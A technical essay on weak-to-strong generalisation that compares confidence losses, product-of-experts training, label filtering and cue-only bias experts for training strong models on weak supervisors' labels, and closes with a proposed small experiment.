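With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly on items the supervisors got wrong, and they overfitted less. When the gap between the models was large, using gold labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 in ordinary training.

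The gain from the confidence loss depends on a large gap between the supervisor and the student. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it lowered accuracy. Other methods did better outside the language tasks. Burns and colleagues got their best results in chess by passing labels through a chain of models of intermediate size, and in reward modelling by first fine-tuning the student on the task's text without labels.

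Later tests on newer models are mixed too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained students with 7 to 14 billion parameters to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The confidence loss gave a lower PGR than ordinary training in all five of their comparisons on this dataset, for example 27% instead of 53%.

### Putting the product in the target

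Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that closely resembles a product of experts. For each class, they multiply the supervisor's probability by the student's, then renormalise to get the training target. They hold the target fixed at each step, so the gradient flows only through the student's prediction. In preliminary experiments, this "product confidence loss" consistently beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean brought no improvement. The product loss doesn't need a threshold computed over the batch, so it might extend to text generation.

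Product-of-experts training puts the same product in the prediction instead of the target. With soft labels, the pushes on the student's logits are:

- **Product of experts:** softmax(w) − softmax(w + m)
- **Product in the target:** softmax(w + m) − softmax(m)

The two methods' pushes add up to softmax(w) − softmax(m), the push in ordinary training, so each method keeps the part of that push that the other removes.

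The table shows how this works for a statement that the supervisor labels "true" with 95% confidence. One student gives "true" a probability of 1%, and another gives it 60%. The prediction and target columns are for the 1% student. The confidence loss uses α = 0.75 and a threshold of 50%.

| Method | Prediction in the loss | Target | Push towards "true", student at 1% | Push towards "true", student at 60% |
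|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, soft label | 1% | 95% | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Product of experts, soft label | 16% | 95% | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Product of experts, hard label | 16% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Confidence loss | 1% | 24% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Product in the target | 1% | 16% | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Where the student disagrees, the product of experts only slightly weakens the ordinary push toward the supervisor's label, from 0.94 to 0.79 or 0.84. The supervisor's logit of 2.94 can't outweigh the student's −4.60, so the combined prediction is still "false", and the loss treats that as a large error. The confidence loss and the product target cut the push by three quarters or more.

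The last column shows the opposite pattern. A student that leans towards "true" without being sure could learn something from a confident supervisor. It learns at about the ordinary rate under the confidence loss and the product target, but learns almost nothing under the product of experts. The product of experts therefore removes the pressure from an unsure student while keeping most of it on a student with firm views of its own.

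These are the pushes at a single moment, and the comparison changes as training goes on. Suppose again that the student's logit on this one statement moves freely, at a speed equal to the push. Ordinary training takes the student from 1% to 10% for "true" in 2.6 units of time, the product of experts with a hard label takes 4.3, and the product target takes 7.8. But the product of experts slows down sharply once the student is unsure. It takes 23 units to bring the student from 1% to 50%, compared with 12 for the product target and 6 for ordinary training. The product of experts therefore delays the student's switch to "true" the longest, but it reduces the student's initial confidence faster than the product target does.

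The product target is a sensible way to combine two independent predictions once, but training repeats the combination at every step. After the first step, the student's prediction already includes some of the supervisor's evidence, and the next step counts that evidence again. A free logit therefore never settles, and the student eventually adopts the supervisor's answer.

The confidence loss does have a resting point. As long as the student's own hard answer is "false", its target for "true" is (1 − α) × c, where α is the weight on the student's own answer and c is the supervisor's confidence in "true". With α = 0.75 and c = 95%, the student settles at 24%, less sure than before but still answering "false". For any α of at least 0.5, the resting point is below 50% however confident the supervisor is.

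During the warm-up, however, the supervisor can still overturn the student's answer. When the supervisor is 95% confident, the target stays above 50% until α reaches 0.47, which happens 13% of the way through training for the largest students and 19% for the others.

Protecting the student's answers is useful only if those answers are good. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) compares these losses on three question-answering datasets. The student is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B, and the supervisor is either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B. The table gives the PGR in percent.

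| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product in the target | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |

Here the product target does about as well as the confidence loss, and on CosmosQA with the stronger supervisor it does much better, so Burns and colleagues' ranking of the two may not hold in general. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, both methods left the student worse than its supervisor. With ordinary training, the student had reached only 66% accuracy on BoolQ, compared with the supervisor's 65%, so its own answers probably contained little worth reinforcing.

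### Choosing labels by confidence

Another approach is to train with the ordinary loss on only the supervisor's most confident labels. If the supervisor is calibrated, these are also its most accurate labels. In the earlier example of 500 labels at 95% confidence and 500 at 60%, keeping only the confident half raises label accuracy from 77.5% to 95%, while product-of-experts weighting lowers the weighted label accuracy below 77.5%.

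Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident, on both the language tasks and chess. This filtering helped when the weak labels were very bad, with an accuracy of about 60%, but was no longer useful once they were 70% to 80% accurate. Confident labels are good training data, but in the usual range of accuracy a student seems to do about as well with the uncertain ones left in.

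Theory gives one reason why a student can cope with a supervisor's errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a supervisor that labels some items correctly, labels others wrongly and abstains on the rest. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Define a neighbourhood for each item, such as its paraphrases or the items close to it in some model's representation.
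2. Assume "expansion". For any sizeable set U of badly labelled items, the neighbours of U make up a large share of the well-labelled items. Formally, P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q, where B is the set of bad items, A the set of good ones, and N(U) all the neighbours of U. (The c here is a constant, not the supervisor's confidence.)
3. Assume that the student gives most items the same answer as most of their neighbours.
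4. A student that copies the errors in U must then also get many of the well-labelled neighbours wrong. This raises its training loss, so copying doesn't pay.

The same reasoning applies to items the supervisor abstains on, because the student carries over answers from labelled neighbours. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan describe a supervisor that calls a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can reproduce these two rules exactly and learn nothing else. A simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model of sentence meaning, does better than the rules on the documents they label and reasonably well on the rest. Lang and colleagues also show how to check expansion on real data and found evidence for it, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

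In this account, the correct labels around an error fix it. We can use this account to work out what the product of experts would do. Suppose the supervisor labels one item wrongly with 60% confidence and its neighbours correctly with 95% confidence, and an undecided student must give them all the same answer.

In ordinary training on hard labels, every label pushes with the same strength, so it takes two correct neighbours to outweigh the error. With soft labels, one is enough, because a confident correct label pushes with 0.45 and the uncertain wrong one with 0.10. In the product of experts with hard labels, the error pushes with 0.40 and each correct neighbour with 0.05, so it takes nine. Weighting by 1 − c therefore weakens the mechanism that makes weak-to-strong training work.

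### Choosing labels by something other than confidence

Recent methods estimate reliability from information that the supervisor's stated probability doesn't contain. Lang, Huang and Li predict whether the student already knows the answer. They have the student answer questions from a dataset with gold labels, mark which answers are right, and train a classifier on the student to predict from the question whether the student will answer correctly. They call its output P(IK), the probability that "I know".

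One weak-to-strong method uses the student's own answer as the label wherever P(IK) exceeds 0.8, however confident the supervisor is. For the remaining items, it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar items. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, PGR rose to 65% on SciQ, 15% on BoolQ and 35% on CosmosQA, so this method avoided the other two methods' losses on BoolQ. With Qwen-1.8B, PGR was 71%, 41% and 45%, respectively.

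Not all of this gain comes from choosing labels. The method also uses gold labels from ARC, a separate science dataset, which the baselines in the table don't have. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, a version that trained the classifier on the same gold labels without using it to select labels reached 64%, 33% and 30%. Selecting labels mattered most on CosmosQA. The method also depends on the classifier working on the new task. After training on ARC, the classifier distinguished known from unknown questions fairly well on the three test datasets, but did no better than chance on grade-school maths problems.

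*Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small neural network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is right, using the supervisor's internal activations at the last word of the answer. The network is trained on a dataset with gold labels and then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

The experiments compare this filter with random selection, selection by the supervisor's own confidence, and gold labels, using the same number of examples each time. The table shows the largest students' accuracy in percent. The supervisors were the smallest models in each family, OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. "Knowledge" is the average over five multiple-choice tests, and "chess" is the share of puzzles solved.

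| Training labels | Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | Chess, OLMo2-13B | Chess, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, random | 74.7 | 86.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Weak labels, most confident | 75.1 | 85.7 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Weak labels, most trusted | 80.9 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| Gold labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

On the knowledge tests, choosing the most confident labels instead of random ones changed accuracy by less than half a point for all eight students. Both sets were the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the lack of improvement. In chess, selecting by confidence usually helped, mostly by one to three points. The filter based on internal activations did better than both confidence and random selection in nearly every case, which suggests that the supervisor contains information about its own errors that is missing from its output probabilities,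 and so unavailable to a bias expert made from them.

The Qwen supervisor solves only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the chess labels that the filter kept were correct. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, so the students might have benefited from easy examples instead of correct labels. A control experiment drew random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set. Compared with ordinary random selection, this helped the two smaller students by about three points but made the two larger ones slightly worse. Difficulty therefore explains some of the filter's gain for the smaller students and none of it for the larger ones.

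The filter needs gold labels from a related dataset, and it works less well when the task format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

When there are several supervisors, their agreement is another sign that a label is reliable. Jeon and colleagues study supervisors that label data unlike the data they were trained on. On 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image, an ordinary student did worse than its supervisor. Their method trains several weak models and first trains the student only on items where all of them agree, weighting them equally. It then uses all the data and learns how much weight to give each supervisor. Without the first stage, the student could give more weight to whichever supervisor's predictions happened to resemble its own before training.

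On three image datasets with this kind of shift, the average PGR was 1.8% for ordinary training, 2.8% for the confidence loss, 10.4% for an equal mix of three supervisors and 16.1% for the full method. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. Selecting items by agreement contributed little of the improvement by itself. Training on only the agreed items gave 50.1% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for all items and 52.0% for the full method.

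### The case for uncertain labels

So far, filters based on confidence or agreement alone have brought small gains at best, which suggests that uncertain labels are useful. One reason is that a strong student can average out random errors. Suppose 101 items all depend on the same fact, and each has a 60% chance of being labeled correctly, independently of the others. There is then about a 98% chance that most of the labels are correct. A filter that removed all 101 items would discard a nearly certain answer.

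The averaging fails when the errors share a cause. If the supervisor labels these items wrongly because it misunderstands the fact, all 101 labels are likely to be wrong. Real weak supervisors make both kinds of error, and we can't tell which kind from their confidence alone.

If the supervisor is calibrated and its errors are independent, each label should count in proportion to its log odds, by Bayes' rule. The log odds are 2.94 at 95% confidence and 0.41 at 60%, so the confident label should count about 7 times as much as the uncertain one. For an undecided student, ordinary training on soft labels comes closest to this, at 4.5 times. On hard labels, ordinary training counts the two equally, and the product of experts favours the uncertain one. Soft labels already do most of the weighting that thresholding is meant to do, which may partly explain why thresholding added so little on the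 language tasks. It can't be the whole explanation, because Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess, where the labels were hard.

Uncertain items also tend to lie near the supervisor's decision boundary. These items can be the most informative about where the true boundary lies, and a student trained only on clear cases may not learn to handle difficult ones. Burns and colleagues tested a similar case by training only on easy items with gold labels, which removed the effect of label errors. For language tasks, they defined an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that consistently gets it right. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy generally rose as they included harder items, though large models often did well when trained on easy ones alone. In chess, students trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did no better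 than the same models without fine-tuning.

This is the best argument for giving more weight to uncertain items, as the product of experts does. But it supports training on those items, not on the supervisor's labels for them. A label the supervisor gives with 60% confidence is wrong 40% of the time. The chess students' hard puzzles would have come with gold labels. The selective method of Lang, Huang and Li gets some of the benefit by keeping such items and replacing the label where the student is more likely to be right.

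Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) argue in *DC-W2S* for keeping some of the unreliable labels as well. They train a model to score each step in a chain of biological reasoning, such as an argument about whether switching off one gene affects another. Several automated supervisors label each step as correct or incorrect. Chan and colleagues sort the steps into four groups by whether the supervisors agree on the step itself and whether they agree on the 20 most similar steps. They then choose training examples so that each group supplies about a quarter of the steps.

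Their reason is that steps on which all the supervisors agree are often trivial, steps on which none agree are mostly noise, and training mainly on either kind hinders the student. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps. However, these supervisors have access to the correct final answer when they judge the steps, so even their disputed labels use information that an ordinary weak supervisor doesn't have.

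## When could a weak model still serve as the expert, and how could that be tested?

A supervisor can't act as the expert on its own labels, because its predictions already contain all the information in them. A weak model could still serve as the expert, but only if some of the labels come from another source or the expert's predictions capture less information than the labels contain.

### Adding a few gold labels

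With gold labels, the supervisor's confident mistakes again give the student its strongest corrections, but a small gold set contains few of them. The calibrated supervisor from the earlier example gives half its labels with 95% confidence and half with 60%. Among 200 statements with gold labels, it gets about 45 wrong, only 5 of them with 95% confidence. Collecting 100 confident mistakes would take about 4,000 gold labels. Those labels would also have to be for statements the supervisor wasn't trained on, because it has probably fitted many of its training examples, which hides the errors the student should be trained on.

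Removing the expert at test time is also harder to justify when the expert is the weak supervisor. In the "nobody" example, removing the expert lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 57% to 43%, which was worthwhile only because the cue stops working elsewhere. Most of a supervisor's knowledge keeps working, so it would make more sense to keep the supervisor and use w + m at test time. The student would then correct the supervisor instead of replacing it, but both models would have to be run.

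In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) analyse a related scheme in which the teacher estimates the errors in the student's predictions instead of supplying the targets. For kernel methods, a classical family of statistical models, they prove that this scheme reaches the best possible error rate, while a student that matches the teacher's outputs keeps a constant error however much data it gets. Estimating errors normally requires observed outcomes to compare with the predictions, so this gain also seems to depend on outcomes that the teacher didn't generate.

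Any gain from the product would have to be measured against training the student directly on the same gold labels. A strong student may need very few of them. Burns and colleagues tested their models on seven language tasks with five gold-labeled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. For their largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. If the student already knows the task, the product can improve little on this baseline.

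Li and Cai suggest using gold labels to choose how much weight to give each supervisor, which takes fewer labels. For linear students and squared loss, choosing the weights for m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student's representation is. In a simplified statistical model, they show that weak supervisors plus gold labels can beat any method that uses the gold labels alone. This happens when gold labels are scarce relative to the task's complexity and the best mix of supervisors captures most of the signal.

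All of this assumes that gold labels are available. Burns and colleagues note that none will exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated their experiments on open models, argues that developers will need some trustworthy labels anyway, to check whether the student generalised as intended. Using labels for training leaves fewer for that check.

### Labels from one supervisor, expert from another

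Suppose supervisor A writes soft labels and a different weak model, B, is the expert. Write a and b for their logits. The gradient is softmax(b + m) − softmax(a), which is zero when

m = a − b + a constant

The student's probability for each class is therefore proportional to A's probability divided by B's. In logarithms this is log A − log B, or what A's prediction adds to B's. The table shows some two-class cases.

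| A's probability of "true" | B's probability of "true" | Student's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 93% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 17% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% |

When A and B favour the same answer, the student favours it only if A is more confident than B. When they disagree, the student favours A's answer and is more confident in it than A was.

The product helps when the evidence A shares with B is less reliable at test time than the evidence only A has. Suppose A combines two independent pieces of evidence, one that B also has and that is right 80% of the time, and one that only A has and that is right 70% of the time. A follows the stronger piece when they conflict, so A is right 80% of the time. Subtracting B leaves the student with the weaker piece and 70% accuracy. If the shared evidence is instead a cue that is right only half the time on test data, A drops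 to 50% and the student still gets 70%. If the shared evidence is right 80% of the time but the evidence only A has is pure noise, the student is left guessing while A is still right 80% of the time.

A more general difficulty is that subtracting one supervisor's logit from the other's cancels the correct logit. If each supervisor's logit is the correct logit f plus an error, so that a = f + e_A and b = f + e_B, then a − b = e_A − e_B. Li and Cai require their supervisors' weights to add up to 1 for a similar reason, since otherwise the target itself becomes part of the error. Here the weights are +1 and −1, which add up to 0.

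Using the expert at half strength fixes this. The student's logit becomes a − b/2, which gives the same decisions as 2a − b = f + 2e_A − e_B, so the errors cancel when B's errors are twice A's. For example, suppose a true statement has f = 1. If a = −0.5 and b = −2, both supervisors classify it as false, but the student's logit is 0.5, so it assigns "true" a probability of 62%. If b = 2 instead, B is right, but the student's logit is −1.5. Subtracting B then amplifies A's error, lowering the probability of "true" from A's 38% to 18%.

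The same pattern holds when A gives hard labels. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and B is always 70% confident. An undecided student gets a push of 0.3 when A's label matches B's answer and 0.7 when it doesn't.

- If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of items, where A's labels are 90% accurate. On the other 38%, A's labels are 63% accurate. The product gives the less accurate group the stronger push, and the weighted accuracy of the labels falls from 80% to 74%.
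- If B is wrong on every item that A gets wrong, A is right whenever they disagree. The weighted accuracy rises to 82%.

The best expert would share all of A's mistakes and make more of its own. Perhaps a smaller model with the same training would do this. Jeon and colleagues, whose method combines several supervisors, take the opposite approach and first train on the items where all the supervisors agree.

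How A compares with the student also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether the similarity between a supervisor and an untrained student predicts the student's gain, using 12 model pairs and 15 of Burns and colleagues' tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend both on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other. An expert that removed the knowledge the student lacks would lose the benefit of this complementarity.

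### An expert that sees only a suspected cue

An expert can also differ from the weak supervisor's labels because it sees less of the input than the supervisor did. Suppose a weak supervisor judges which of two answers is better, and someone suspects that it favours longer ones. A small model that receives only the two lengths can learn to predict the supervisor's labels without any gold labels. If the supervisor picks the longer answer 70% of the time, the expert gives the longer answer a 70% probability on every pair, a logit of 0.85.

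As with the "nobody" cue, the pushes towards longer and shorter answers then cancel, so an undecided student learns nothing from length alone. It still learns from the supervisor's other evidence. A confident label that favours the longer answer gives a push of 0.3, compared with 0.05 if the supervisor were the expert and 95% confident.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, come closest to this design. They trained a reward model on human preferences, which they suspect favour longer answers, so the bias would be in the labels. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the expert 560 million. They gave the expert a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, to destroy the meaning of the text and leave coarse features such as length. They trained the expert jointly with the main model, unlike the experts discussed so far. After training, the main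 model's rewards depended less on length, and they report better chatbot answers as a result. However, a small model with noisy input can still learn more than length, so the expert may have absorbed some legitimate preferences too.

A length-only expert removes everything that length predicts, including any real link between length and quality. If longer answers are in fact better 60% of the time, then 0.41 of the expert's 0.85 logit for length is correct, and only the remaining 0.44 is the supervisor's bias. An expert at full strength removes both. Scaling it to about half strength would fix this, but choosing that scale requires gold labels to measure the 60%.

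Weon and Kang (*When Residualization Helps an Audit*, 2026) tested a similar subtraction on already trained models. Their method, residualisation, predicts a model's score from surface features and subtracts the prediction. They used a public reward model to score solutions to 353 short programming problems. Each problem had a correct and a buggy solution, both with and without added comments. They checked correctness by running the code, so comments couldn't affect the result.

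The reward model preferred a short correct solution to a commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time. After residualisation, this rose to 58.6%. The effect of comments on the score shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gap between correct and buggy code moved by less than 0.01. This is the result one would want from a cue-only expert, but Weon and Kang also found several limits:

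- **The wrong cue can make things worse.** The model rewarded explanatory descriptions at the top of a function but penalised a single bare comment line. Correcting for length alone increased the effect of the descriptions on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62.
- **The correction didn't carry over.** On three other styles of edit, it overshot on one, reduced the effect on another and increased it on the third.
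- **Gains in one place came with losses elsewhere.** On a task of finding the sentence that answers a question, they used AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Where surface features alone gave the wrong answer, AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.882. Over the whole dataset, it fell from 0.932 to 0.836.
- **Removing the cue can remove the truth.** They sampled solutions so that correct ones were mostly commented and buggy ones mostly weren't, then corrected three AI judges that had shown no overall preference for comments. When the two features fully coincided, the judges' success rate at picking the correct solution fell by 27 to 33 points.

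Their method adjusts a score after training, while an expert changes what the student learns, so these effects may differ in size with an expert. The last limit follows from the subtraction itself and would apply to both. Removing a cue from the score may also leave it in the model, since Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased models still encode the bias.

A simple cue might explain little of a modern supervisor's behaviour. On one dataset, Weon and Kang's surface features explained 31% and 36% of the variation in two older models' scores, but only 3% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's. They tested four current-generation judges, which they consider too few to say how common this is.

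### Which errors can an expert remove?

The suitable expert depends on the structure of the errors, which Burns and colleagues varied in three sets of experiments. The first was a synthetic test that used linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a science question dataset. Supervisors were trained on 10,000 items using only the first k features, and each then wrote hard labels for another 13,000. Students gained little from a supervisor they could copy exactly, but a lot from randomly flipped labels. When the labels came from a 300-feature supervisor and were also randomly flipped, the student was about as accurate as that supervisor without the flips, so it filtered out the noise and kept the copied errors.

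In the second set of experiments, they fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that all had the same error rate. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For each of the others, they flipped gold labels either at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the items where the strong model trained on gold labels was least confident or most confidently correct. Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, whereas those trained on a real supervisor's labels started to copy its errors.

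A length-only expert would do nothing to correct errors on the longest prompts. In a balanced task, flipping the labels of long prompts still leaves about half of them "true" and half "false", so length doesn't predict the label, even though it shows which labels are wrong. The expert therefore gives each class 50%, and the student trains as it would without the expert. A cue-only expert works only if the cue favours a particular answer.

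In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues stated the supervisor's answer in every prompt, which left students with almost no gain on average, even with the confidence loss. A cue-only expert wouldn't help either, because it could predict every label from the added sentence alone and would be no different from using the supervisor as the expert.

### What has been run so far

The published experiments with the most suitable set-ups tested other methods. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B with four losses: ordinary cross-entropy, the confidence loss, a penalty on uncertain predictions, and training only on items the student was unsure about. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nothing else they tried helped consistently.

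*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes five of the methods that Claude agents found in Anthropic's project. None uses the supervisor as a bias expert, and two do roughly the opposite. The first trains initially on the half of the labels with the highest confidence, and reached a PGR of 0.68. The second estimates how reliable each weak label is, then multiplies that evidence by the strong model's own prediction to make new labels. It reached 0.78. Both figures are for a single dataset.

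### A small test

Wen and colleagues have released code for a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, each of which takes less than two hours to fine-tune. EleutherAI's code would also do. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the predictions about the products don't depend on size. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose a balanced two-class dataset. Train the supervisor on gold labels for one half and have it label the other. Keep about 5,000 more items with gold labels for testing.
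2. Make five sets of labels with the same error rate: the supervisor's own labels, random flips, flips on the longest prompts, the supervisor's labels with its answer added to the prompt, and a set in which length favours one answer. For the last, change "false" to "true" on the longest prompts until the number of errors matches.
3. Where no model wrote the labels, treat their source as a supervisor whose confidence in every label equals the labels' accuracy.
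4. Train students on each set with ordinary training, the product with soft labels, the product with hard labels, a length-only expert and the confidence loss. With three random seeds, this takes 75 runs.
5. Throughout training, record accuracy, AUC and two agreement rates: R, the share of items on which the student agrees with the supervisor where the supervisor is right, and W, the same share where it is wrong.

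With two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. If s is the supervisor's accuracy, then

student's accuracy = s × R + (1 − s) × (1 − W)

For a supervisor with 75% accuracy, a 10-point fall in W raises accuracy by 2.5 points, while a 10-point fall in R lowers it by 7.5. To improve accuracy, a method that reduces copying therefore has to lower W by more than three times as much as it lowers R. Total agreement can't show whether a method does this.

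The table lists the predictions for the supervisor's own labels. The first and last rows are based on earlier experiments, and the others follow from the loss.

| Method | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | W rises as training continues | W stays flat, so there is no copying to remove |
| Product, soft labels | Logits shrink towards zero and AUC stays at or below its starting value | AUC rises clearly with most seeds |
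| Product, hard labels | R and W rise more slowly than in ordinary training, and W is no lower at the same R | W is clearly lower at the same R |
| Length-only expert | Close to ordinary training, unless length predicts the supervisor's labels | A large change in R or W when length predicts nothing |
| Confidence loss | W falls more than R if the student is much stronger | R falls as much as W despite a large gap between the models |

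Three details could make the test's results misleading. Burns and colleagues initialized their students' classification layer with the pretrained model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so a student may already give useful answers before training, and its starting scores are the right baseline. A student that initially answers "true" to nearly everything could also gain accuracy just by answering "true" less often, which is why the soft-label prediction uses AUC. Finally, stopping when the combined model best matches the weak labels doesn't work for a product of experts. A student that gives both answers equal probability leaves the supervisor's answers unchanged, so the match is perfect before training starts.

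The hard-label product is the most likely to look successful by accident. It slows learning, so after a fixed number of steps it may have copied less than ordinary training and score higher. Ordinary training might do the same with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, so the two methods have to be compared at equal R. If the product still had a lower W, the argument that it delays learning good and bad labels alike would be wrong for real students.

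The methods should differ more on the other label sets. With random flips, ordinary training should produce a student much more accurate than its labels, while the soft-label product should learn nothing. When length favours "true", training with the length-only expert should beat ordinary training. The expert becomes nearly certain of "true" on long prompts, so those examples almost drop out of training, leaving mostly the shorter prompts, whose labels are all correct. If the student still did no better than with ordinary training, either what it learned on short prompts didn't transfer to long ones or the expert didn't learn the length cue.

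The most severe test of the theory would be an extra run with soft labels and the supervisor's logits multiplied by 1.5. The ideal student then reverses every supervisor decision, so a supervisor with 75% accuracy should produce a student with 25%. With limited training the student may not get that far, but its accuracy should at least fall well below its starting value. If accuracy rose instead, what the student learned in pretraining would matter more than the loss, and the predicted end points would be a poor guide to the other runs.
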